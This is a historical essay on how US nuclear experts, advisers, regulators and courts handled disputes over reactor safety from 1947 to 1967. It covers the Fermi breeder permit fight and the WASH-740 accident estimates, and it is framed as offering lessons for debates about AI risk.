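# How nuclear experts settled internal disputes over reactor safety, and what this offers disputes over AI risk

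## Reactors, their safety systems and the people who judged them

Reactor safety engineering aims to keep the radioactive material inside a nuclear reactor away from the people outside it. In the United States, formal review of reactor designs began in 1947, when the federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up a committee of outside experts to do it. From then until the early 1980s, engineers, laboratory scientists, advisers and regulators had to judge whether safety systems would work in accidents that nobody had staged, and how often such accidents would happen. They often disagreed, and tried to settle their disputes through advisory letters, task forces, public hearings, lawsuits, numerical rules and outside reviews. People who argue today about the risks of advanced AI face a similar difficulty, because nobody can safely test some of the failures they fear.

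### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

A nuclear plant makes electricity much as a coal plant does, by boiling water and sending the steam through a turbine. The heat comes from fission, in which neutrons split uranium nuclei. In the light-water reactors that most American utilities bought, ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons, which makes fission more efficient. The fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside thin zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. Bundles of these tubes form the core, which sits in a steel pressure vessel with walls five to twelve inches thick.

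Operators can stop fission quickly by driving control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. But the radioactive fragments that fission leaves in the fuel keep giving off heat as they decay, and operators cannot stop this. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, an extract from a US Department of Energy handbook, puts this decay heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% after an hour and 1% after a day. The European Nuclear Society's *residual heat* entry gives about 5% for the first seconds, so 5 to 7% is a fair figure for one second after shutdown.

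These small percentages amount to a lot of heat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing from the AEC in 1975. Its *Reactor Safety Study* of that year described a typical plant as generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity from about 3,200 megawatts of heat. Seven per cent of that heat is 224 megawatts. A day after shutdown the core would still produce about 32 megawatts, roughly what ten thousand electric kettles draw, and its output would fall slowly after that.

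### How a loss-of-coolant accident unfolds

According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of AEC regulation, by the mid-1960s reactor experts worried most about an accident in which the cooling water escaped through a broken pipe. The water in the cooling system is at 50 to 100 times the pressure in a car tyre. The NRC's study considered breaks ranging from a half-inch hole to a complete cut through a main pipe about three feet wide, with water pouring out of both ends. When a pipe breaks, some of the water flashes to steam and blasts out into the building, which engineers call the blowdown. A large break also ends the chain reaction, because no water is left to slow the neutrons, and the power drops to the few per cent that decay heat supplies.

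The fuel now has no water around it and heats up fast. In the worst case, the core could overheat in seconds. Uranium oxide does not melt until about 5,000°F (2,760°C), and zirconium until about 3,600°F (1,980°C), but hot zirconium reacts with steam well below either temperature. The reaction releases more heat, produces hydrogen that can burn or explode, and makes the metal brittle. Brittle tubes can shatter, and a core that has collapsed into rubble is much harder to cool than one with open channels between its fuel rods. So the emergency water has to arrive before the cladding fails, which can happen before the fuel melts.

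The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) supplies that water through pumps, tanks and pipes separate from the normal cooling. High-pressure systems deal mainly with small breaks and low-pressure systems with large ones, and there are spares in case some parts fail. It was easy to show that the pumps ran, but much harder to show that the water would reach and cool a hot core in the turmoil of a blowdown. By 1967 experts were also asking whether cold water on hot steel might crack the pressure vessel.

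If emergency cooling failed, the core would melt, fall to the bottom of the vessel and melt through it. The last barrier is the containment, a sealed steel and concrete building up to twenty storeys high. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that molten fuel would get through the concrete floor half a day to a day after the accident, and that the soil underneath would trap most of what came out. The accident would be worse if hydrogen, together with carbon dioxide from the decomposing concrete, built up enough pressure to burst the building above ground, or if molten fuel fell into water and caused a steam explosion.

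These nominally separate lines of defence can fail together. If a plant loses all electric power during such an accident, the emergency pumps stop, along with the sprays that wash radioactivity out of the containment air and the equipment that removes heat from the building. The core melts, and pressure rises in the containment building, which is the only structure still holding the radioactive material in.

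### One agency with two duties

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and decided whether reactors were safe enough. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for encouraging a commercial nuclear industry and for protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC also made nuclear weapons, which took most of its attention and money. Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, decided policy by majority vote. One of them, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that he worried the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". According to Walker, this was a common opinion among AEC officials.

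Promotion and safety did not always conflict, since a bad accident would have hurt the industry too, but they did conflict over timing. Answering a technical question might take years of experiments, while utilities wanted their permits right away. The law set up licensing in two steps, a construction permit first and an operating licence once the plant was built. To get the construction permit, the applicant had to offer "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not endanger the public, which is much less than proof. Construction could therefore start while technical questions were still open.

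Inside the AEC, the regulatory staff reviewed the applications. Harold Price, a lawyer, ran this group from 1954. In 1961 the five commissioners removed it from the control of the general manager, who directed the rest of the agency, but Price still answered to the same commissioners. He also depended for evidence on the AEC's reactor development division, which was responsible for both getting new reactors to work and running the safety research. By November 1966 Peter Morris, the head of licensing reviews, was describing his staff as "swamped".

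The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) gave a second opinion. It grew out of the committee of 1947, and *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) describes that committee's early years. By the 1960s the ACRS had fifteen part-time members, mostly from universities and national laboratories, who usually met for three days a month. The AEC barred anyone then working in the nuclear industry from membership. From 1957 the law required the committee to review every plant and publish its advice. It could advise against a permit but had no power to refuse one. Members who strongly disagreed with the committee's advice could add a dissent. Like the staff, the members favoured nuclear power, but they had less at stake in its rapid growth.

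The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the AEC in Congress. It handled all atomic legislation, and by the early 1960s it authorised the AEC's whole budget, so the AEC could not turn to another committee if the two fell out. It mostly pressed the AEC to move faster. In 1956 two of its members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, sponsored a bill that would have made the AEC build six power plants itself, and the House narrowly rejected it.

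Much of the technical knowledge was held by the AEC's contractors, which had about 125,000 employees in 1969, compared with about 7,200 at the AEC itself. Contractors ran the national laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Argonne in Illinois and Brookhaven in New York, and a contractor also carried out the reactor tests in Idaho. The AEC paid for this work, so scientists at these sites who doubted its position on safety were disagreeing with their funder.

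Vendors designed and sold the reactors, and utilities bought and operated the plants. Two vendors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had 77% of the orders by 1968. When the AEC began to ask for better emergency cooling in 1966, a General Electric executive, Robert Richards, told the regulatory staff that vendors were worried about the cost of the new equipment and that utilities were worried about delays to construction and licensing.

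The law required a public hearing before any construction permit was issued, and citizens or groups could join it as full parties, known as intervenors. A board of one hearing examiner and two technical experts heard the case. The regulator's staff and the applicant settled their differences beforehand, and no applicant went to a hearing while the staff opposed the permit, so an intervenor faced a company and a regulator that already agreed. Anyone who lost could appeal to the commissioners and then to the federal courts.

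Observers had pointed out this conflict of interest soon after 1954. The AEC and the Joint Committee both decided against a separate regulator because they thought qualified nuclear engineers were scarce and two agencies would probably quarrel. Instead, they put outside experts on the hearing boards and restricted private contact between the staff and the commissioners during a case. Congress split the AEC in 1974, and the NRC opened the following year.

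### Three reasons a safety claim may lack a test

Everyone in these disputes could say that some safety claim was "untested", and the word covered three quite different situations.

Sometimes experts lack an answer because nobody has run a test that is possible with enough money and time. In the mid-1960s, for example, no one had tested emergency cooling in a working reactor after a deliberate loss of coolant. The AEC was building a small reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), to stage such accidents, but the project ran years late.

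In other cases engineers can run a test, but only on something smaller or different, and they then argue about how far the results apply to a full-size plant. Nobody would break the main pipe of a full-size commercial plant to see what happened. LOFT was designed to produce 50 megawatts of heat, about one sixty-fourth as much as the typical plant in the NRC's study, and the earlier semiscale tests used a still simpler model with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Theos Thompson, an ACRS member from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried that people would apply a few LOFT results "across the board" when each held only for its own conditions.

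Experts sometimes agreed that a full test was impossible but disagreed about whether to approve the reactor. In 1964 the regulatory staff opposed a permit for a plant at Bodega Bay in California, largely because the utility's design for preventing earthquake damage could not be tested. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) objected that engineers can never test every new feature and must eventually rely on physics and established engineering principles. Both positions are reasonable, but the staff's rule would have stopped most large engineering projects if applied everywhere, and the ACRS's rule works only if someone has thought of the right physics.

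Finally, the event may be too rare to observe. Here a short calculation shows how bad the problem is. Suppose that serious accidents happen at a constant average rate of *r* per reactor-year, one reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. The chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is *e*^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95% level, set that chance equal to 5% and solve:

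*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = 2.996 / *n*, or about 3/*n*.

In a 1975 study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that American commercial reactors of the types it examined had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record alone could only rule out rates above about one melting accident per 67 reactor-years. The Commission estimated a rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years by combining the failure rates of individual parts, a method now known as probabilistic risk assessment. The operating record was too short to distinguish between the two rates.

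Safety experts often had a much smaller number in mind. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that in 1950 the ACRS's predecessor said its concerns about the AEC's plutonium reactors would be dispelled if the risk were shown to be one in a million. Some twenty years later, the regulatory staff adopted the same figure as an informal goal for major accidents. Supporting it from experience would take about three million accident-free reactor-years, or 30,000 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

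Even this is too optimistic, because the formula treats all reactor-years as alike. The plants on order in the late 1960s were far larger than those that had built up the record, and their designs kept changing. Nobody had measured the probabilities of the possible accidents. In practice, designers listed the accidents they considered "credible" and provided against those. Bartel gives the example of losing outside electric power, which was on the list, and of a meteor strike, which was not.

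### Weinberg's "trans-science"

In his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*, published in the journal *Minerva*, Oak Ridge director Alvin Weinberg called such questions trans-scientific. They are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science, but science cannot answer them. One of his examples was a catastrophic reactor accident with a calculated probability of one in ten million per reactor per year. To check that figure directly, he wrote, one might build 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years. By the arithmetic above, even that would not be enough. At the stated rate, ten million reactor-years would produce one accident on average, with a 37% chance of none, and a record with no accidents would support only an upper limit of three in ten million per reactor per year.

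He did not think calculation could fill the gap. Analysts can multiply the failure rates of components, many of which they know from tests, but they have no proof that they have thought of every way the plant can fail. Radiation biology had the same problem. An experimenter would need about eight billion mice to detect directly whether a dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit then in force for the public, raises their mutation rate by half a per cent.

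Weinberg also used the word for predictions about individual human behaviour, where the subject is too variable, and for choices between scientific priorities, which depend on values. This stretches the term rather far. His distinction between two kinds of question within a single technical problem is more useful for reactor disputes. What happens if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor fails just as the turbine shuts down is a scientific question, and experts agree that the result would be a catastrophe unless there were further countermeasures. But qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once, which is a trans-scientific question.

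The distinction mattered to him because he wanted a different procedure for each kind of question. He thought scientific questions should be settled by experiment and by criticism from other experts. For trans-scientific questions, he thought adversary hearings were probably the best method available, partly because cross-examination can force scientists to admit where their knowledge stops. He was firm that the dispute over emergency cooling was scientific, and he feared that public pressure would force a decision before the experts had finished. He seems right about the physics, but regulators still had plants to license in the meantime.

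Harold Green, a law professor whom Weinberg cites, argued that at hearings the public's representatives usually knew less than the applicant's, and that the regulatory staff sided with the applicant against them. Weinberg replied that many applicants found the staff's reviews painfully slow and thorough. Both could be true, since staff who had been hard on a company in private for a year would still defend the result in public.

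The physicist Harvey Brooks answered Weinberg that same year in a letter to the journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*. He found the idea useful but thought it failed to separate questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. The difference affects what a regulator can do. If a question about emergency cooling is open only because nobody has done the experiment, the regulator can order the experiment and withhold permits, or grant them on cautious terms, until the results come in. But no experiment will measure a one-in-a-million accident rate within the working life of any plant, so waiting for a result amounts to refusing the licence.

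## 1947–1961: safety advisers are overruled on the Fermi reactor

The AEC's first safety advisers had few experiments and no accident record to judge reactors by, so they asked for reactors to be built far from people. The physicist Edward Teller chaired the Reactor Safeguards Committee for its first six years. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the committee told designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to add equipment that would prevent it. Members then tried to think of something worse, and if they found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. Teller wrote that "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic".

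The committee's first engineer disagreed with this approach and told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience with real machines. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. Teller's friends called the group the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

### Ignorance converted into miles

The committee also proposed a rule for how far people should live from a reactor. Bartel gives it as:

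exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

One of the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had a power of 250 megawatts, or 250,000 kilowatts. The square root of 250,000 is 500, so the radius is 5 miles. A plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, about the size utilities were ordering twenty years later, would need a radius of about 17 miles. The excluded area grows in direct proportion to power, from about 79 square miles for the Hanford reactor to about 940 for the larger plant.

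The formula had no term for the quality of the design because the committee could not say how much safety equipment reduced the risk. A reactor with excellent equipment therefore got the same circle as one with poor equipment. The committee defended the distances by citing "our present state of knowledge", and in the late 1940s nobody had the evidence to justify a smaller circle. One AEC veteran remembered the rule as "very conservative and, for reactors now operating, very unrealistic", and he may well have been right.

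Hanford could not comply. The site was huge and remote, but it held several reactors, and some of the circles the committee drew around them crossed the site boundary. These reactors also worried the committee most, because they had developed problems that the designers of the emergency shutdown equipment had not foreseen. The AEC would not close them because it needed the plutonium for weapons. The committee asked General Electric, which ran the site, for "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any, and the reactors kept running without them.

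In a 1953 memorandum called "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster", General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford proposed a way to estimate the probability of a disaster that nobody had ever seen. He reasoned that a disaster would be the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, each common enough to study. Analysts could therefore estimate the probability of each link separately and combine the estimates into a probability for the whole chain.

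General Electric gave up on producing realistic figures after eight months. Its staff struggled to imagine all the paths to failure, a problem Weinberg would also point out in 1972, and their failure records did not suit the statistical method. According to Bartel, the staff trained in statistics had little grasp of how a reactor worked, while those who understood reactors could not handle the mathematics. Multiplying the estimates also compounded their errors. If an accident requires five independent failures and each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 243. The company kept studying component failures, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they still had no working model of the whole system.

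### A breeder reactor on Lake Erie

In 1953 the AEC formed the ACRS by merging Teller's committee with a panel that had advised on reactor sites. The following year Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, and the ACRS soon had a much harder case than Hanford. Walker Cisler, president of the Detroit Edison utility, had formed a consortium called the Power Reactor Development Company. It wanted to build a 100-megawatt plant, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, on Lake Erie, seven miles from the town of Monroe and about thirty from both Detroit and Toledo.

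Teller's formula gives a radius of about 5.5 miles, or some 94 square miles of land, for a reactor producing 300 megawatts of heat, the figure one of the company's consultants later used as an example. The company's site covered 900 acres, or about 1.4 square miles. The company was relying on a gastight steel containment building to make up for the shorter distance.

The plant was to be a fast breeder. It would have no water or other material to slow the neutrons, which would cause fission while still moving at thousands of miles per second. Some neutrons would escape into a surrounding blanket of uranium-238 and turn it into plutonium, so that the reactor would make at least as much fuel as it burned. Liquid sodium would cool the reactor. It carries heat away very well, but it can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

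The main safety question was what the reactor would do as it got hotter. In a reactor with a negative temperature coefficient, a hotter core slows the chain reaction, which tends to stabilize the reactor. With a positive coefficient, heat speeds up the reaction, which makes more heat, and past a certain point no operator can react in time. The AEC's one small fast breeder, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I in Idaho, had a positive coefficient under some conditions.

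On 29 November 1955, scientists there were investigating this by raising the power while cutting the coolant flow. They knew the core might melt. The operator misunderstood an order and began to lower the control rods with a slow motor. The chief scientist saw the mistake and hit the fast shutdown. The incident took two seconds, and part of the core melted. Later analysis traced the power surge to fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

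### The letter of June 1956

The ACRS had been talking to the company since early 1955 through a subcommittee led by Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who would later answer Weinberg on trans-science. The subcommittee was open to the site but warned that the company's safety case rested on calculations that had not been confirmed by experiment. In March 1956 Wayne Jens, a physicist working for the company, described three hypothetical accidents to the subcommittee. In one, the sodium boiled away and the blanket squeezed the core together. He estimated that this would release as much energy as five tons of TNT. In another, melted fuel collected at the bottom of the vessel and restarted the chain reaction, and then the rest of the core fell on top of it. He had not yet calculated how much energy that would release.

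The full committee met on 3 June and sent its advice to the AEC's general manager three days later. It knew of no "facts or calculations" that showed the reactor to be unsafe at the site. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the company could run it there without danger to the public. It doubted that the company would have enough evidence by the planned start-up unless the AEC expanded its own research, and even then it was "impossible to say". The committee wanted:

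- an explanation of the positive coefficient in Idaho, including tests on a new core built so that the rods could not bow
- simulator studies and "oscillator" experiments, in which operators disturb the reaction slightly and measure the response, to show that the coefficient would be negative and large enough to prevent melting
- calculations and mechanical mock-ups of a melting core, to show that falling fuel could not suddenly form a critical mass and that the containment would survive
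- faster work on a larger Idaho breeder, Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, which the AEC should turn into a true prototype if the melting studies failed to settle the matter

That second Idaho reactor was not due to run until 1959, about when the company hoped to start its own plant.

All the members had agreed to the letter, but it was a compromise. Brooks told the AEC staff on 21 June that he was about 95% confident the experiments would give the assurance required, while some colleagues were as low as 50%. A few wanted a prototype at a remote site however well the experiments went. None of this was in the letter, although the range of confidence would have been very useful to the people deciding on the permit.

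Brooks then wrote two more letters. In one he said that the committee's job was to take the most cautious view of the danger, and that the commissioners should decide what probability of an accident they would accept. In the other he said the only serious safety argument against a licence was the lack of a prototype. Experiments can answer questions people have already thought of, he wrote, but new machines also produce surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail", and a prototype is built to find them.

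### Murray's disclosure and the permit

The AEC treated the letter as an internal document. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, gave the company a copy in mid-June, but nobody sent one to the Joint Committee. On 28 June, before the AEC had decided whether to issue the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House appropriations subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend.

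Commissioner Thomas Murray testified the next day and read out the letter's conclusions. He was partly arguing for money, since the subcommittee had cut a $55 million research request to $15 million and the letter showed why the research mattered. But he also went to Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman of the Joint Committee, and, by Anderson's account, warned him that the AEC meant to ignore the danger signs and issue the permit anyway. Mazuzan and Walker suspect that Murray's running feud with Strauss also motivated him.

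Anderson asked for the letter. The commissioners worried that advisers would be less frank if outsiders could read their advice, so when they sent him the letter they asked him to keep it "administratively confidential". Anderson sent it back. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for the letter, and the AEC refused him even though the applicant had a copy. The concern about frankness had some merit, but this unequal access made it hard to defend. In October the AEC published the letter and told the Joint Committee that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

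Meanwhile the company promised to run many of the tests that the ACRS wanted. Price's staff agreed with the committee about what was unknown, but were more optimistic. They expected the company and the AEC to solve the problems before anyone applied for an operating licence. They also thought that the containment could hold the worst credible accident, and that any gaps in knowledge had a "negligible probability" of making the contained reactor unsafe.

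The commissioners voted on the permit at the start of August. Murray asked the ACRS chairman, Rogers McCullough, whether the committee had changed its view since June. McCullough said it had not, and Murray opposed the permit. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not normally issue a permit before it was satisfied on safety, but he thought that waiting might delay an important programme and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. Murray asked for the press release to mention the split, and the others refused.

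It is unclear whether the commissioners overruled the ACRS. In its June letter, the committee did not say whether the AEC should issue a construction permit, and Brooks told the staff that he did not know whether it should. A week after the vote, McCullough wrote to his committee that the AEC had not gone against their advice, since it had tied the permit to the experiments, and called the result "temporarily a happy solution". By the time of the hearing the next year, though, he was also working as Price's deputy. The commissioners certainly overruled the more cautious committee members, who wanted a prototype first.

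### The unions' challenge

Three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC on 31 August to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Their motives were mixed. Organised labour wanted the government to build reactors, the House had just defeated a bill that would have required it to, and an election was coming. Democrats on the Joint Committee had discussed a legal challenge with a union official on the day the AEC issued the permit. These politics made it easy for Strauss to treat the objections as an attack on private enterprise, though they had no bearing on whether the reactor was safe.

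The AEC granted the hearing, its first on a contested reactor, but let construction continue. In December 1956 Price told AEC employees not to testify voluntarily except for the agency, and warned its consultants that testifying might expose them to prosecution under conflict-of-interest laws. The general manager later narrowed the warning, but too late to help the unions. Almost every expert in the field depended on the AEC for work, and none volunteered to testify for the unions.

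The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, made his case largely by questioning the ACRS members. Four of them told him they stood by the June letter, though research had moved on. The most useful technical exchange was between Hans Bethe, a physicist advising the company, and Manson Benedict, one of the cautious members. Bethe said oscillator tests at 50 to 100 megawatts would reveal an instability that became dangerous only at 300, so operators could find it safely in the finished plant. Benedict accepted the principle, and by this stage the two disagreed mainly about the order of the work. Benedict wanted the AEC to establish the cause of the Idaho instability and prove the method on fast reactors before anyone tried it near Detroit.

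Midway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million of research and other help and to waive its fuel charges for up to five years. Sigal called the agency's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia". The builders worked throughout the hearing, which ended in August 1957, and the wait for the commissioners' final decision, which upheld the permit in May 1959.

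### Two steps and "reasonable assurance"

The unions then went to court, where the argument was about the AEC's two-step licensing, first for construction and then for operation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the AEC to license a plant's operation only if it would give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The phrase "reasonable assurance" came from the AEC's own regulations. Under section 50.35, an applicant could get a construction permit with technical information missing if the AEC had reasonable assurance that the company would supply it later and could build and run a plant of that general type at the site without undue risk. This was a forecast about an unfinished design. The Fermi permit used the same phrase for the later judgement on the final design, which would have to give reasonable assurance that operation would not endanger the public.

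The AEC argued that this was the sensible way to develop a new technology, because engineers learn a lot while they build, and that the company would get no operating licence if the answers turned out badly. The unions replied that a finished plant would create "irresistible pressure" to run it. The commissioners called this "quite absurd", because the company had taken the financial risk "with its eyes wide open". They had explained why the AEC would owe the company nothing if it refused the licence, but they had not addressed the pressure on the AEC itself, which had put its own research money and reputation into the project.

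In June 1960 an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the unions. Judge Henry Edgerton held that the AEC had to reach the same safety finding before construction as before operation, and that it needed "compelling reasons" to put a reactor near so many people. Judge Warren Burger dissented, arguing that the AEC had to be free to proceed step by step where so much was uncertain. He refused to assume that the agency would relax its standards to rescue investors.

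A year later the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961) reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan asked whether the AEC had to be as sure of the first finding as of the second, and the majority decided that it did not. The AEC could wait to make a definitive finding until the company applied to operate the plant. The majority also rejected the "compelling reasons" test and refused to assume that the AEC would abuse its powers at the second step.

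Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, wrote the dissent. He argued that the company would have spent millions by the time of the second decision, when "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He added that no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant'". He also had support from a 1954 Senate exchange, which the text of the U.S. Supreme Court decision records. Senator Hubert Humphrey had asked whether the Act's safety section applied directly to construction permits. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper said it did, and Humphrey withdrew an amendment on the subject.

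The majority thought Congress had since accepted the two-step procedure, because the Joint Committee had never proposed changing it. Anderson had already complained about this argument to the government's lawyer, Archibald Cox, saying the committee had held back only because the case was in the courts. Cox acknowledged to him that a government victory would leave disputed safety questions to the AEC, so the AEC could make mistakes "which no one else can correct". No court ever ruled on whether the Fermi reactor was safe.

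### The ACRS gets a place in law

Congress had changed the rules for the advisers well before the case ended. After the AEC issued the permit, Anderson had the Joint Committee's staff study AEC licensing, and in March 1957 he introduced a bill based on their work. It made the ACRS a permanent body by law, so the AEC could no longer reorganise it at will. It also required the ACRS to review every application for a power or test reactor and publish its report, and the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application.

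The AEC disliked nearly all of Anderson's reforms. Commissioner Willard Libby feared that good people would leave the committee if their individual positions became public, and the general manager expected the changes to make reports blander and licensing slower. But the AEC badly wanted another bill, the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would cover accident damages beyond what private insurers would pay. A General Electric executive had told Congress that without it the company would stop work on a large plant in Illinois. WASH-740, a study of worst-case accidents, was part of the same debate. Anderson attached his reforms to the insurance bill, the AEC gave way, and President Eisenhower signed the Act in September 1957.

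Representative Chet Holifield wanted to go further and bar the AEC from issuing a licence after an adverse ACRS report, which he said would give the committee "some teeth". The House overwhelmingly rejected his proposal. The AEC could still have issued the Fermi permit under the new law, but only after publishing the letter and holding the hearing.

### The accident of 1966

The reactor started running in the 1960s, and on 5 October 1966 two of its fuel assemblies partly melted. A piece of zirconium sheet had come loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel. The sheet was one of several that the designers had added late, as a safety measure. Operators shut the reactor down, and the accident harmed nobody outside the plant. Douglas cited the accident in a 1974 U.S. Supreme Court case, *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy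 Commission*. He noted that the plant had never returned to regular operation and quoted his own earlier warning about white elephants.

The ACRS said in 1956 that the evidence was too thin to give assurance, which was true regardless of the accident ten years later. The committee had never predicted an accident, and this one was not on its list, since neither bowed rods nor a positive temperature coefficient caused it. The staff had expected any surprise to stay inside the containment, and they could claim some support for that view, but so little fuel melted that the accident hardly tested the building.

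Brooks's warning was the most accurate. He had warned about trivial details that nobody thinks to test, and a loose piece of sheet metal is a good example. Even so, a prototype would have exposed the problem only if it had included the same late addition and that piece had also come loose.

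## 1957–1967: worst-case estimates and the end of reliance on containment

In March 1957, while the unions were still fighting the Fermi permit, the AEC sent Congress its first estimate of what a reactor disaster would do to the public. Senator Anderson had asked for it the previous summer to find out how large the claims under the Price-Anderson insurance bill might be. The engineer Kenneth Downes led the work at Brookhaven National Laboratory for the AEC. The report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, became known by its document number, WASH-740.

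### The 1957 estimate

Downes's team imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat about thirty miles from a major city. It had run for 180 days, so it held nearly its full stock of radioactive material. The team considered releases of different sizes. If the containment held, the public would only have to pay for evacuation and lose the use of some land. In the worst case, half the fission products escaped. The team worked through that case for wet and dry weather, day and night, and two particle sizes. Estimated deaths ranged from zero to 3,400, injuries from zero to 43,000, and property damage from $500,000 to $7 billion.

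People remembered the top of each range, although the same release might kill nobody if the weather and the particle size were favourable. WASH-740 also did not call $7 billion a ceiling, because worse combinations of conditions were conceivable.

The team had more trouble estimating the probability. There was too little operating experience and too little data on separate failures to calculate a figure, so they polled experts. Some refused on principle, and others feared that any number they gave would be mistaken for knowledge. The few who answered put the chance of a major release outside the containment between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor-year. Wellock summarises this as roughly one in a million, but the answers differed by a factor of 10,000, and the team admitted that such figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

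WASH-740 still used the experts' estimates. It took the most pessimistic one, a one in 100,000 chance of a major accident per reactor per year, and assumed 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, which works out at three deaths a year on average. That gave each American a yearly risk of about one in fifty million, compared with about one in 5,000 for car accidents. The comparison depends on the one in 100,000 estimate, which was the most pessimistic only among the experts who were willing to guess.

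Congress passed the insurance law with total cover of $560 million, about a twelfth of the worst-case damage. Opponents of nuclear power came to cite WASH-740 often, and Dixy Lee Ray, a later chairman of the AEC, called it an "albatross around our necks".

### The update that the AEC did not publish

The insurance law was due to expire in August 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Representative Holifield asked Commissioner James Ramey, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update WASH-740 before it requested an extension, and Ramey said yes. Walker has used the AEC's files to trace what followed.

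Downes led the Brookhaven team again. Clifford Beck, a physicist and the deputy director of the regulatory staff, chaired a steering committee drawn mostly from the AEC. At its first meeting, the committee agreed to aim for objectivity and to keep the report free of both "over-pessimism", which might turn the public against nuclear energy, and anything that looked like a "white-wash".

Some members expected lower estimates than in 1957, since engineers had learned a lot and added safety equipment. But plants had also grown. Brookhaven now assumed a reactor generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, which would produce about six times as much heat as the 1957 model and hold correspondingly more radioactive material. Downes thought his task was to find the worst accident that nobody could show to be impossible. His team therefore assumed that the core melted, the safety equipment failed and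 the containment had a large hole in it, perhaps because someone had left a door open. One estimate was 45,000 deaths. The radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and the team put the damage at $17 billion.

AEC officials objected that a study that ignored the safety equipment was pointless. William Cottrell, who coordinated safety research at Oak Ridge, complained that Brookhaven had left out his laboratory's experiments, which he thought would greatly reduce the estimated consequences. Downes replied to such complaints that the mitigating effects were unproven, too small to matter or liable to fail. Stanley Szawlewicz, of the reactor development division, suggested studying "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards". David Okrent, who represented the ACRS on the steering committee, grumbled that his colleagues hoped another group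 would "supply optimistic probabilities".

The AEC was in an awkward position whichever assumptions Brookhaven used. If Brookhaven assumed the containment worked, the estimated damage outside the plant would be so small that owners would hardly need government insurance. If it assumed the containment failed, the figures would alarm people living near proposed plants and help the coal industry, which was campaigning against the insurance law.

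The AEC needed a good reason to believe that the worst case was extremely unlikely. Beck turned to the Planning Research Corporation, which was already working on probability methods for the AEC. Its analysts started from about 1,500 reactor-years of American experience with various types of reactor. They were 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. This is the 3/*n* rule again, since 3/1,500 is 1/500. A second estimate, which combined expert judgement, failure data and block diagrams of the safety systems, was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year.

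| Basis of the estimate | Chance of a major accident per reactor-year | What it implies for 1,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of experts, 1957 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | One accident every 100 years to one every million years |
| Operating record, 1964–65 | At most 1 in 500 | At most two accidents a year |
| Judgement, failure data and diagrams, 1964–65 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ | One accident every 100,000 years to one every 10 trillion years |

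According to Wellock, the regulatory staff considered both new estimates useless. The one based on the operating record was only a ceiling, and mostly reflected how short that record was. The AEC would have struggled to reassure anyone with a figure that allowed for two disasters a year. The analysts believed the real chance was smaller, and wrote that a rate as high as one in 500 would raise "serious reservations about the safety of nuclear reactors".

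The estimate based on judgement and diagrams was reassuring but very hard to believe. Even its pessimistic end implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. Its two ends differed by a factor of 100 million, and nobody could check it against experience. Beck also knew that plants had suffered hundreds of minor incidents in the previous seven years, and that in several cases cracks or corrosion could have led to a serious accident. Strictly speaking, the two estimates did not conflict, because this one lay below the ceiling set by the other. But the gap between them was at least 200,000-fold, and the AEC had no evidence to show where in that gap the true figure was.

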